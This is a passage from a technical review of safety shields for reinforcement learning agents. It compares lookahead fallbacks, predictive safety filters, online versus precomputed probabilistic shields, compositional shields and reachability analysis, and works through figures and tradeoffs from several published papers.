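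Searching for a good response makes the tree grow exponentially again. Ten sampled actions per state over the published depth of five steps give 100,000 sequences. Banerjee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and limit it to 100 expansions, which cover 1,000 states. MCTS is risky in a shield that relies on it to find accidents, but here every state in the tree has to pass the recoverability check, so a poor search reduces the agent's reward without making it less safe.

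When the shield intervenes, planning takes 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised, single-threaded Python. For the braking car, the plan would arrive four decisions too late, though a shield with a time limit could brake in the meantime. Banerjee and colleagues also measured how many expansions the search needed to reach ten states at a given depth, and the number grew roughly exponentially between depths of two and nine.

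They prove a bound on recovery regret, the reward the agent loses because the shield's action isn't the best one:

$$RR = \mathbb{E}\left[ I(s)\left( V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_b(s)) \right) \right].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the shield intervenes in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from $s$, and $Q^*(s,\pi_b(s))$ is the return from taking the shield's action once and then acting optimally. As the planner's search effort grows without limit, the regret falls to order $\gamma^n$. In the proof, the bound is $2B\gamma^n$, where $B$ is the largest error in the agent's estimate $Q$.

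This decrease is exponential but can be slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, a depth of five multiplies the bound by 0.95, and halving it takes 69 steps. At the published depth, the accuracy of $Q$ matters much more. The proof also assumes that the planner could have chosen the best route, which is true only if the fallback can recover from every state along it. If the best route is to change lanes late, and the fallback can only brake, the planner can't take that route at any depth.

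Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, five with a fixed environment and eight with moving obstacles. In several of the eight, the agent has to pass through gaps in rotating walls to reach a goal in the middle. The dynamic version had the fewest interventions, followed by plain MPS. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic version's shield intervened 21.3 times per episode on average, 76 percent less than the 90.4 times for plain MPS.

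The improvement was uneven. In one task with moving obstacles, interventions fell from 144.1 to 9.3 per episode for an agent that could accelerate in any direction, but only from 144.9 to 105.2 for a two-wheeled robot. In the hardest task, which had rotating walls, the plain shield kept pushing the freely accelerating agent back from the first gap, and in most training runs the agent never got past it. The agent's average return was −0.9 with the plain shield and 13.0 with the dynamic version. Both shields are provably safe given an exact deterministic model, so these results measure only how much the shields interfere with the agent.

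Depth mattered less than the regret bound might suggest. In the hardest task, planning one step ahead didn't work, but planning five steps ahead eventually performed as well as planning nine, though it took longer to reach that level.

### A safe list of actions and two steps of planning

The same problem occurs in small environments where the shield can determine exactly which actions are safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) starts from a safety controller that lists the allowed actions in each state, like the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute in advance. The robot takes only listed actions, so it is provably safe, but the proof takes the controller as given.

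The shield therefore looks ahead only to choose well among the safe actions. The agent uses Dyna-Q, a learning method that keeps a table of expected rewards and improves it with both real and simulated steps. If the agent's policy would soon lead to a forbidden action, the shield copies the part of the table that covers nearby states. It then simulates many steps in those states, replacing each unsafe action with a safe one, and updates the copy with the results. The agent acts on the updated copy, after one more check that its action is allowed.

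Jin and colleagues trained the robot in gridworlds of at most 7 by 7 cells and then changed the layout. When new obstacles blocked the usual path, the robot got stuck forever if the shield only stopped it before a collision. With a prediction horizon of $N=0$, it went in circles. With $N=1$ it reached the goal on paths 6.2 percent longer than the shortest, and with $N=2$ they were 4.6 percent longer. Part of the extra length comes from occasional random safe actions, which help the robot escape loops.

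The time per step rose from 1.15 seconds for $N=1$ to 1.76 seconds for $N=2$. A Dyna-Q agent retrained in the new layout took 0.72 seconds, so planning added roughly 0.4 seconds for $N=1$ and 1.0 seconds for $N=2$, which is a lot for a grid of 49 cells. In another test, a gate on the usual path stayed closed until the third time step. The simple stopping shield did best in that test because waiting happened to be the right choice, and the predictive shield's paths were 5 to 7 percent longer.

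Jin and colleagues show that their method finds the best safe path only if the obstacles don't move, the model is complete and the horizon covers all reachable states. Moving obstacles are much harder to plan for, because an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in their gridworlds.

### Filters that solve for the nearest safe action

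Control engineers have a way to search for a fallback without building a tree. In model predictive control, a controller solves an optimisation problem for a whole sequence of controls, applies the first one, and solves the problem again at the next step. A predictive safety filter uses this method to change the agent's action as little as possible. If the agent proposes action $a$ in state $x_0$, the filter solves

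$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2$$

on the conditions that the controls $u_k$ are within the system's limits, that every predicted state is safe, and that the last state $x_N$ lies in an invariant safe set.

The solution includes its own fallback, because after the first control, the remaining controls still lead to the invariant set, where the known policy can keep the system. The problem therefore has a solution at the next step too, a property called recursive feasibility. MPS uses the same induction, but the filter can find a new plan at every step. If the solver fails or takes too long, the filter can carry out the rest of the last plan.

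Bastani describes a related method, model predictive safety certification, in which the agent takes its chosen action if such a plan exists from the next state and otherwise follows the plan from the current state. These methods are proven safe if the model, or a bound on its error, is correct.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the form of the dynamics. If they are linear and the limits are flat boundaries around a convex region, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, which can be done in polynomial time. For a car with a steering control and a brake, a 40-step plan has only 80 unknowns. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem harder, and so does an obstacle that the car can pass on either side, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right leads into the obstacle. A solver may then miss a plan that exists, which makes the filter too cautious but not unsafe.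 Bastani says this difficulty is why earlier work on safety certification focused on linear systems and why MPS simulates a fallback instead.

### Five steps in less than a millisecond

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, make the problem linear by learning a linear model. Their method, RAMPS, fits

$$z_{k+1} = A z_k + B u_k + c + w_k,$$

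where $z$ is either the state itself or a longer list of learned features in which the motion is closer to linear. The error $w_k$ may change each component by at most $\varepsilon$. Before each action, RAMPS solves a quadratic program for the safe action nearest to the agent's, with a horizon of up to five steps. It uses the longest horizon for which it finds a solution.

Safety checks often need to look more than one step ahead. Torque on a pendulum changes its speed within one step but its angle only in the next. A one-step check on the angle therefore gives the same result for every action. Adding a second step lets the check distinguish between actions and intervene in time.

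Model error is the reason for not looking much further. RAMPS moves each safety boundary inwards by the largest error that could build up. For a boundary with direction $p$, the margin after $j$ steps is

$$E_j = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \| p^{\top} A^k \|_1 .$$

Suppose the model of the braking car is off by up to 5 centimetres in position and 5 centimetres per second in speed at each step. The margin needed to cover these errors grows from 0.3 metres after five steps to 5.9 metres after 40, because speed errors keep adding to position errors. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the margin for model error, violations continued throughout training regardless of the other settings.

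Five steps cover half a second, but the car needs four seconds to stop. RAMPS partly makes up for this with a decay rule, which limits how fast the distance to a boundary may shrink. If the distance to the truck may shrink by at most 2.5 percent per step, a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 80 metres away, and braking at 5 m/s² is just enough to follow the rule from then on. If the limit is 5 percent, the car can wait until it is 40 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², which it can't do. A suitable limit depends on how well the car brakes, which the designer of a fallback also needs to know.

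RAMPS has no invariant set at the end of its plan, so a solution at one step doesn't guarantee a solution at the next. Its safety theorem assumes that a solution exists at every step and that the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the tests, the program had a solution in more than 98 percent of steps, and a backup policy took over in the rest. This rate can't replace a proof by induction that a solution exists at every step.

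The error bound is also only statistical. RAMPS estimates $\varepsilon$ from a sample of prediction errors, and the error at each step can exceed it with probability up to $\delta$. The bound is therefore guaranteed to hold over $K$ steps only with probability at least $1-K\delta$. With the recommended 99th percentile of the errors and 10,000 samples, the formula for $\delta$ gives about 0.047, so the guaranteed probability reaches zero by 22 steps. Even with unlimited data, $\delta$ can't fall below 0.01 at that percentile, so the guaranteed probability is zero from 100 steps on.

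The case for RAMPS therefore rests on its measurements. The average computation took 0.23 milliseconds per step for a pendulum and 0.40 for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the average number of violations during training for RAMPS with learned features and two different learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and for whichever of the four competing methods did best on each task:

| Task | RAMPS with SAC | RAMPS with PPO | Best other method |
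|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | 53 | 87 |
| Hopper | 49 | 172 | 459 |
| Cheetah | 21 | 26 | 122 |
| Ant | 242 | 111 | 1,221 |
| Humanoid | 11 | 154 | 172 |

The humanoid's state has 348 dimensions, far too many to list its possible states in a table. With SAC, RAMPS reduced violations on the humanoid by 94 percent compared with the best other method. With PPO, the difference was well within the variation between runs.

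Ambadkar and colleagues also tried dynamic MPS on the walking robots and report that it and three other methods failed to train stably and accumulated over 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The theorem of Banerjee and colleagues rules out any violation when the model is exact and the fallback is valid, so at least one of its assumptions can't have held. The theorem is therefore of little use for a robot that nobody can model exactly or reliably bring to rest.

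### When a finite horizon is enough

A shield can do without a fallback and an invariant set if irrecoverable states lead to violations soon enough for the check to detect them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that any sequence of $H^*$ actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation. If a check finds a single safe path of $H^*$ steps, the state at the start of that path must be recoverable, so a safe continuation without any time limit exists, even though the check hasn't found it. In a deterministic environment, a shield that examines the next action and the $H^*$ steps after it can keep the agent safe forever.

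Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian, where $H^*$ is the time the car takes to stop. For the car at 20 m/s, this is 40 steps. The assumption limits how far ahead the shield has to search, but that still leaves $9 \times 10^{27}$ paths.

Thomas and colleagues avoid the search at decision time by training the agent to choose safe actions. They change the reward so that an unsafe state lasts forever and costs $C$ at every step. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for at most $H^*$ steps before the penalty begins. A safe action can earn at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore always worth more if

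$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.11 for $H^* = 10$ and 0.49 for $H^* = 40$. It has to grow with $H^*$ because discounting makes a distant accident count for less.

If the model is imperfect, Thomas and colleagues require it to predict a set of possible next states that always contains the real one. They score each action by the worst state in this set. They prove that the highest-scoring action is safe if its score is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the minimum reward forever. Far from the agent's past experience, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

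The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested differs from the one in their proof, so the evidence for its safety is experimental. It uses several neural networks as its model and averages over their predictions, because scoring by the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. It trains on simulated rollouts of ten steps. The rollouts should be longer than $H^*$, but $H^*$ is unknown for the four simulated robots in the tests. Longer rollouts would be more likely to exceed it but would also accumulate more model error. Thomas and colleagues report fewer violations than several methods that learn without a model, with competitive rewards.

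## Can the check be computed earlier or in a smaller model?

Shields that rely on a fallback do most of their computing between actions, while the system keeps moving. A shield can also do the work before the agent starts, as in the safety game, or while the agent is on its way to its next decision. In both cases the amount of work depends on how many states the shield has to cover, and a smaller model has fewer states.

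### All states in advance, or only the next few

Suppose a robot and a forklift share a floor of 100 by 100 cells. At each step, each stays put or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells, and the forklift chooses at random. Each has 10,000 possible positions, so there are 100 million states. For a horizon of ten steps, backward induction fills in ten rows of 100 million entries, or a billion in total.

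An online shield does its computing during operation and considers only states that can follow the current one. After $t$ steps, the robot and the forklift can each be in at most $2t^2+2t+1$ cells, so there are at most

$$(2t^2+2t+1)^2$$

combinations. Added up for $t=0$ to 9, that makes about 80,000 entries per decision. (After the tenth step, the shield needs only the safety labels.)

| | Shield computed in advance | Online shield |
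|---|---|---|
| Entries before the start | 1 billion | 0 |
| Entries per decision | 0 (a lookup) | up to 80,000 |
| Total after 1,000 decisions | 1 billion | up to 80 million |
| Total after 1 million decisions | 1 billion | up to 80 billion |
| Memory, at 8 bytes per number | 4 gigabytes | about 1 megabyte |

The two totals are equal after about 12,500 decisions, or three and a half hours if the robot decides once a second. The precomputed shield is therefore better for a training run with millions of decisions, and the online one is better for a robot that spends an hour in an unfamiliar building. The 4 gigabytes hold five risks per state, one for each action. Storing only "allow" or "block" takes 63 megabytes, but the designer then has to compute everything again to change the risk limit. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, list the memory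 and the delay of looking up actions in a huge database among their reasons for computing online.

When the floor changes, some of the stored risks become wrong. If someone puts a shelf in one cell, the ten-step risk can change only in states where the robot or the forklift is within ten cells of the shelf. That is at most 4.4 million of the 100 million states, so the shield can recompute those entries and keep the rest. An online shield uses the new floor plan from the next decision on. In both cases, someone has to add the shelf to the model first. Könighofer and colleagues also mention the adaptive shields of Pranger and others, which estimate probabilities during operation, update the model and periodically compute a new shield from it.

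### One ghost at a time

The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues are the best-known precomputed shields for random environments. Their model stays small because it includes only what matters for safety. For example, a Pac-Man maze with 50 dots has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of eaten and uneaten dots. If the dots don't influence the ghosts, the model can omit them without changing any of the risks. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the temperature and the delivery address of a drone as other features that a collision check can ignore.

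Jansen and colleagues then run Storm, a program that computes probabilities in MDPs, with a horizon of ten steps. They analyse many MDPs of roughly a million states each, dividing the work among several processor threads. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) report that the computation for a setting with four adversaries took about six hours on a standard notebook. It covered only one adversary at a time, and the shield combined the results during play.

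This avoids multiplying the ghosts' possible positions together. In a maze with 200 cells, a player and four ghosts have $200^5$, or 320 billion, joint positions, whereas a player and one ghost have 40,000. But the separate results can miss a danger that comes from two ghosts together. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor and a ghost approaches from each end. He could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so the smallest achievable risk is zero in each model. Capture is nevertheless certain, and the shield can't infer the danger from the two zeros. This, along with the short horizon, may partly explain why the shielded player still got surrounded.

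If the player's policy is fixed, the sum of the separate risks is at least the joint risk, by the union bound. But if each risk is minimized separately, the sum can be less than the smallest achievable joint risk, because each minimum may come from a different policy.

Shorter training offsets some of the computing time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the work, reports that learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes with the shield, both in Pac-Man and for service robots. The 2025 review cites this version for its claim that shields can handle environments with billions of states. Storm solved models of about a million states, so the billions presumably describe the whole environment rather than any one model.

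### Checking the next crossing on the way there

A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Könighofer and colleagues use this time for the safety check. In their model, the robot chooses a route only in decision states, for example at corners and crossings, and then follows it to the next one. Other agents move around at the same time, and the shield knows the probability of each choice they may make. The check works as follows:

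1. The robot leaves a crossing and enters a corridor of $n$ cells. The shield starts working on the crossing at the other end.
2. It works out where the other agents could be after $n$ steps. The robot makes no choices during this time, so the result is a set of possible situations at the next crossing, each with a probability.
3. From each of these situations, it follows all agents for another $h$ steps. This completes a local MDP that contains only the near future.
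4. For each corridor that the robot could take next, it computes the smallest achievable risk, averaged over the possible situations at the crossing.
5. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

Because the local MDP has a step counter, one backward pass is enough to compute the probabilities. The shield never builds the full model.

The averages in step 4 depend on choices that the other agents haven't made yet. Suppose a forklift is about to turn left with probability 0.3 or right with probability 0.7, and the robot can go north or east at the next crossing:

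| | Risk of going north | Risk of going east |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift turns left | 0.4 | 0 |
| Forklift turns right | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average before the forklift turns | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Könighofer and colleagues use the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues, which allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no larger than the smallest risk among the available actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield would allow both directions, because $0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.06$ is below the smallest risk, 0.07. If the forklift then turns left, going north has a 40 percent risk.

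The shield can therefore update its result each time another agent makes a choice, if there is time before the robot arrives. The update takes little computation because the local MDP already contains the values for both turns, and the shield only reads them from a different starting state. If the other agent turns left, the shield blocks north, and if it turns right, the shield blocks east. A corridor with an average risk of zero needs no update, since it's safe whatever the other agents do.

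A relative limit always leaves the robot at least one option, but it is strictest when the danger is lowest. With $\delta = 0.5$, it blocks a corridor with a one-in-a-million risk if another corridor has no risk, but it allows every corridor if they all have a risk of 50 percent or more. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a fixed limit, with the safest corridor as the fallback if none is safe enough.

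### Seventeen steps in a second

They tested the shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The snakes move through a maze of corridors, collect apples and try to cut each other off, and the shield has to keep its snake from hitting the other one or itself. For snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29, Könighofer and colleagues measured the average and the longest time of 200 checks on a laptop:

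| Horizon after the crossing | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Between 17 and 20 steps, the longest time roughly triples, a factor of about 1.4 per step. This is much less than the factor of 18 for a full search of Atari actions, because a snake makes choices only at crossings. If every cell were a crossing, the local model would grow much faster, and the shield would have almost no time to analyse it.

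Longer snakes made little difference. A table of all game positions grows exponentially with the length of the snakes because their tails can bend at every crossing, but the game can reach only a small fraction of those positions from the current one.

Könighofer and colleagues compare these times, each for a single decision, with the six hours it took to precompute a shield for every decision, using a shorter horizon on a map of similar size. In six hours, an online shield could complete more than 21,600 checks of under a second each, which is a lot for one factory robot but not for a training run. The researchers also estimate that precomputing a shield with a horizon near 30 would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each would take more than ten seconds. But that estimate treats every state as a separate problem, whereas backward induction shares results between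 states.

The online shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so an agent may reach its next decision before the check is complete. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can wait. They also advise that the average time between decisions should exceed the average time for a check, and that the horizon should be longer than the path between any two neighbouring decision states. A car on a motorway can't wait, so it would need a verified fallback for checks that take too long.

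With a horizon of 15, the simplest learning agent never lost a training game through a collision, but agents that trained with a shield came to depend on it. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play recklessly and then had each play 1,000 games. Without a shield, the agent that trained without one won 870 games, and an agent that trained with a strict shield won 698. With the shield on, they won 913 and 906. Penalising the agent for every blocked action during training raised the 698 wins only to 776. An agent that depends on the shield needs its computation for as long as the agent is used. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues found a similar dependence when they switched a shield off suddenly, but they report that agents can learn to imitate the shield if it is phased out slowly.

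### Leaving out what is too far away

Some parts of a model can't affect a bounded check at all. Suppose two agents each move at most one cell per step, and count the distance between them as the number of moves from one to the other. A single step can reduce this distance by at most 2. If they start more than $2H$ cells apart, then after $t$ steps the distance is still greater than

$$2H - 2t,$$

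which is at least zero for every $t \le H$. They therefore can't be in the same cell within $H$ steps. They can't swap cells either, because before the last step they are still at least three cells apart.

For the robot and the forklift with a horizon of ten, the shield can treat all positions more than 20 cells apart as one state with a risk of zero. At most 841 cells lie within 20 moves of any given cell, so at most 8.4 million of the 100 million states remain. This shrinks the ten rows of the table from a billion entries to 84 million without changing any of the risks. The online shield computes 80,000 entries per decision, so precomputation now takes less computation overall after about 1,050 decisions instead of 12,500.

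The saving shrinks as the horizon grows. With 20 steps, up to 33 million states remain, and with 99 or more, no two cells of this floor are far enough apart. Faster agents also need a larger distance. If the forklift moves three cells per step, the limit is $4H$.

When there are several forklifts, the shield can ignore the distant ones only if they don't affect how the near ones move. A forklift 30 cells away can't hit the robot within ten steps, but it could block an aisle and make a closer forklift turn towards the robot. A shield that ignored the distant forklift would miss that possible collision.

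### How a coarse model blocks safe actions

Most simplifications are less exact than this one, so the designer needs to know which errors are harmless. As in the safety game, a shield for avoiding unsafe states can use a model with imaginary transitions, as long as it also includes all the real ones. Carr and colleagues prove this for their shields too. One sentence in their paper reverses the condition, but the definition and theorem are correct. An imaginary second slippery spot on the factory floor, for example, would only make the shield more restrictive.

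If the robot must also reach a goal, extra transitions in the model are no longer harmless. The model could show a route to the goal that doesn't exist on the real floor, and the shield would then let the robot enter an area from which it can never reach the goal. For such requirements, Carr and colleagues require the model to have exactly the real transitions.

Grouping states can add transitions too, because the group has to include the behaviour of all its members. On the factory floor, treating the three belt cells as one state changes nothing in the safety game, since a robot on any of them ends up in the acid. But if the model instead groups the edge with the first belt cell, then in the model a robot that goes *forward* from the dock may be on the belt, where no action helps. The shield therefore blocks *forward* and keeps the robot in the dock forever, although the real edge is safe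 and the robot could always go *back*. The first model has fewer states than the second but doesn't cause this error, because all the states it groups lead to the acid.

In a model of continuous motion, this problem can make all movement look unsafe. In the example of the braking car and the truck, suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the shield groups speeds into bands 5 m/s wide. One step of braking reduces the speed by only 0.5 m/s, so a car at 24 m/s stays in the band from 20 to 25 m/s but gets closer to the truck. The model has to allow this at every step, so it contains a trace in which the car brakes all the way to the truck without leaving the band. No real car does this, but a sound shield has to guard against it and would forbid the car to drive at all.

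Bands of 0.5 m/s would solve the problem but would make the model ten times as large. A better choice of variables can solve it without a finer grid, an approach known as a state-space transformation. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, let

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

be the number of metres that would remain if the car braked to a stop immediately. While the car brakes, $m$ doesn't change. While it holds its speed for one step, $m$ falls by $0.1v$, which is at most 2.5 metres if the car never exceeds 25 m/s. For a car that can only hold its speed or brake, three groups are therefore enough:

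| Metres left after braking | Shield |
|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | allows either action |
| 0 to 2.5 | allows only braking |
| below 0 | too late |

For the car at 20 m/s and 43 metres from the truck, $m$ is 3, and the table gives the same decisions as the simulated fallback. At that speed, the exact boundary between the first two groups would be 2 metres, so the grouping is off by half a metre. The transformation works because it turns a curved boundary between safe and unsafe states into a straight one. But the designer needs to understand the car's braking well enough to find the formula.

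### Dividing a model into regions

Carr and colleagues' shields are for agents that can't fully observe their state. Such a shield tracks the set of states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations, and allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. Finding a policy that certainly avoids the unsafe states and eventually reaches the goal is EXPTIME-complete, and with $n$ states there are $2^n-1$ possible sets.

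Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into regions and compute a smaller shield for each. In one example, a maze, the agent can tell only whether it's in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, and a move may take it one or two cells. They cut the maze into quadrants. Each quadrant's model also includes the neighbouring cells that a single move can reach, as places where the agent stops. The full maze has 65 states and therefore about $4 \times 10^{19}$ possible lists of states, compared with about $10^{11}$ for a quadrant model with 37 states. During operation, the agent may take an action only if all the smaller shields allow it.

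The table shows some of their results. In Refuel, a rover must manage its energy. In Evade, the agent flees from a faster robot, and in Intercept, it tries to catch a robot. For Evade and Intercept, the division is by the quadrants of both the agent and the robot, which makes 16 smaller models. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task | States, whole model | Time | States, smaller model | Total time |
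|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Maze, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | no result | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | no result | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The largest model that Carr and colleagues solved whole has 10,368 states. The largest model of known size that they solved by dividing it has 49,235, about five times as many. This gain is smaller than the one they claim, which is that the method works in environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. They also solved a larger Evade task, but the number of states in its whole model is unknown because that computation didn't finish.

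The safety theorem requires the regions to cover every state and each smaller model to include the starting states in its region. The smaller shields must also track the agent's possible states consistently, so that their lists together make up the list for the whole model. Under these conditions, no allowed action leads directly into an unsafe state.

Even so, there may be no allowed action. Suppose the factory floor has one region with the dock and the edge, and another with the belt, the acid and the goal. The model of the first region ends at belt 1, which isn't itself unsafe, so its shield lets the robot go *on*. From there, every action leads to the acid, so the second region's shield blocks them all. The theorem holds, but the robot still rides into the acid. To prevent this, the designer has to compute the second region before the first and mark belt 1 as unsafe in the first region's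 model. The regions are then no longer independent, and if agents can move between them in both directions, the designer may have to recompute them repeatedly until the markings stop changing.

In Carr and colleagues' experiments, which also required the agent to reach a goal, agents with the smaller shields had no violations during or after training. Agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training. The divided shields made learning somewhat harder, with 75 percent of training runs succeeding, compared with 90 percent for a shield covering the whole model. Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand. They suggest that a program could look for groups of states with few transitions between them, which would leave fewer boundaries where one region depends on another.

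### Calling the shield only where the agent may be wrong

A trained agent usually chooses safe actions, so most of a shield's checks only confirm the agent's choice. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for regions of the input space in which the agent provably needs no shield. Testing can't establish that a shield is unnecessary. Their five best networks for Particle World, a simple navigation task, completed 100 random trials without a collision, but a verification program found that each would choose an unsafe action on some inputs.

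Their method prepares the shield before the agent starts work:

1. A sampling program splits the possible inputs into boxes and labels each box as safe if it finds no unsafe action there. At this point, "safe" means only very likely safe.
2. The verification program Marabou checks every box with that label. If it finds a counterexample, the box becomes unsafe. Otherwise there is a proof that the network acts safely on every input in the box.
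3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which leads to unnecessary calls to the shield but no missed ones.
4. An optional step describes the unsafe boxes with a shorter logical formula.
5. During operation, the agent calls the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe box.

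For Particle World, step 2 took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors, and the other steps together took minutes. The proof applies only to the network that was checked, so further training requires repeating the verification, whereas an ordinary precomputed shield works for any agent.

The next table shows how much longer an episode took to compute with a shield than without one, as a range across five networks for each task. In Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using only local sensors.

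| Task | Share of steps with an active shield | Time with a permanent shield | Time with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The guided shield cut the time by 21 to 71 percent. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou to speed up the procedure, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. They also left out the logical formulas in step 4 because they made the lookup slightly slower.

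Finding the right box also takes time. One navigation network needed the shield in only 1.3 percent of steps, and running the shield at every step made its episodes take 4.5 times as long to compute as with no shield. If the shield were the only added computation, the guided version should have taken about 1.05 times as long as no shield. It took 1.6 times as long, and the lookup probably accounts for most of the difference.

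In these tasks, Marabou can check the network's action directly, for example that it doesn't turn left when there is an obstacle on the left. For dangers further ahead, Marabou would have to verify that the action is one a lookahead shield allows. Somebody would have to compute the allowed actions first, so this method reduces the number of calls to a shield but doesn't shorten the lookahead.

### What current tools can handle

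Until recently, researchers had to write much of the software that connects a precomputed shield to a learning agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that automates this connection. TempestPy builds on Tempest, which uses Storm. Pranger and Könighofer believe Tempest is the only available tool for computing shields in random environments.

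TempestPy computes the smallest achievable risk for every state and action once, before training, and stores the results. The user supplies a model of the environment and a safety property, such as avoiding unsafe states for 15 steps. The user also sets a risk limit and, because a good limit is hard to guess, can change it later without repeating the computation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that had to pass some buildings in the wind. With a 20-step horizon and a limit of 3 or 5 percent, the drone learned to fly between the buildings. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour and earned less reward.

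The user also has to write a translation function that maps the agent's current observation to the corresponding state in the model. The guarantee depends on this function as much as on the model. If the function rounds a distance of 39.6 metres up to 40, the shield may allow a car to keep its speed when it should already be braking. For a collection of small gridworlds called MinigridSafe, the library generates the model from the game, so no translation is needed.

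TempestPy can also replace random behaviour with an opponent that always makes the worst choice for the agent. For the resulting games, Pranger and Könighofer added algorithms that keep the numerical error within known bounds. These bounds matter when the horizon is unlimited, because ordinary value iteration starts with a risk of zero in all safe states and raises it each round. If it stops early, the computed risk is too low and the shield may allow an action that it should block.

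The main limit is still the number of states. Tempest stores each state separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. With a billion states and five actions, the stored risks alone would take 40 gigabytes. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking, which describes large sets of states with compact formulas or diagrams instead of listing each state.

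## How can one check cover a continuum of states?

A compact description of a set can cover more states than any computer could list. A shield for a robot with a continuous position and speed needs such descriptions, because the robot has infinitely many possible states. The robot's sensors also measure position only to within some error, so the shield often has to check a range of possible current states before each action.

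### The gaps between rollouts

Suppose a robot small enough to treat as a point drives straight ahead from somewhere on a line one metre wide, and a thin pole stands somewhere ahead. A hundred rollouts that start one centimetre apart can all miss a pole 5 millimetres thick. Rollouts one millimetre apart would hit this pole but could miss one half a millimetre thick. However many rollouts the shield runs, an obstacle could fit between them, so the hidden-leaf argument applies here too, with infinitely many leaves.

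One rollout can show that nearby starting states are also safe if there is a known limit on how fast nearby traces separate. Suppose the distance between two traces, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, grows by at most 10 percent per step. After 20 steps, they are at most 6.7 times as far apart as at the start. If a rollout always stays at least 10 centimetres away from the unsafe states, every starting state within about 1.5 centimetres of its own is therefore safe too. Covering the one-metre line takes 34 such rollouts. If the starting state has six coordinates that each vary by one metre, it takes $34^6$, or about 1.5 billion. Extending the horizon to 40 steps raises that number to 137 trillion.

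### Following a set instead of a state

Reachability analysis moves a whole set of states forward at once. It starts with a set $R_0$ that contains every state the system may be in, and computes a set for each later step such that

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s,\pi(s),w) \;:\; s \in R_t,\; w \in W \,\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, $\pi$ is the policy, and $W$ contains all possible disturbances. If none of the sets $R_0,\dots,R_H$ contains an unsafe state, every trace from every starting state is safe for $H$ steps. The car on the wet road brakes at 4 to 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, so its possible speeds range from 19.5 to 19.6 m/s after one step and from 15 to 16 m/s after ten. The shield computes one set per step, so doubling the horizon only doubles the number of sets.

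The exact set of next states usually has a complicated shape, so the computation encloses it in a simpler one. This over-approximation contains every state the system can reach and may contain some it can't. If it overlaps the unsafe states, the system may be able to reach one of them, or the overlap may contain only unreachable states. A shield that requires proof of safety has to block the action in both cases.

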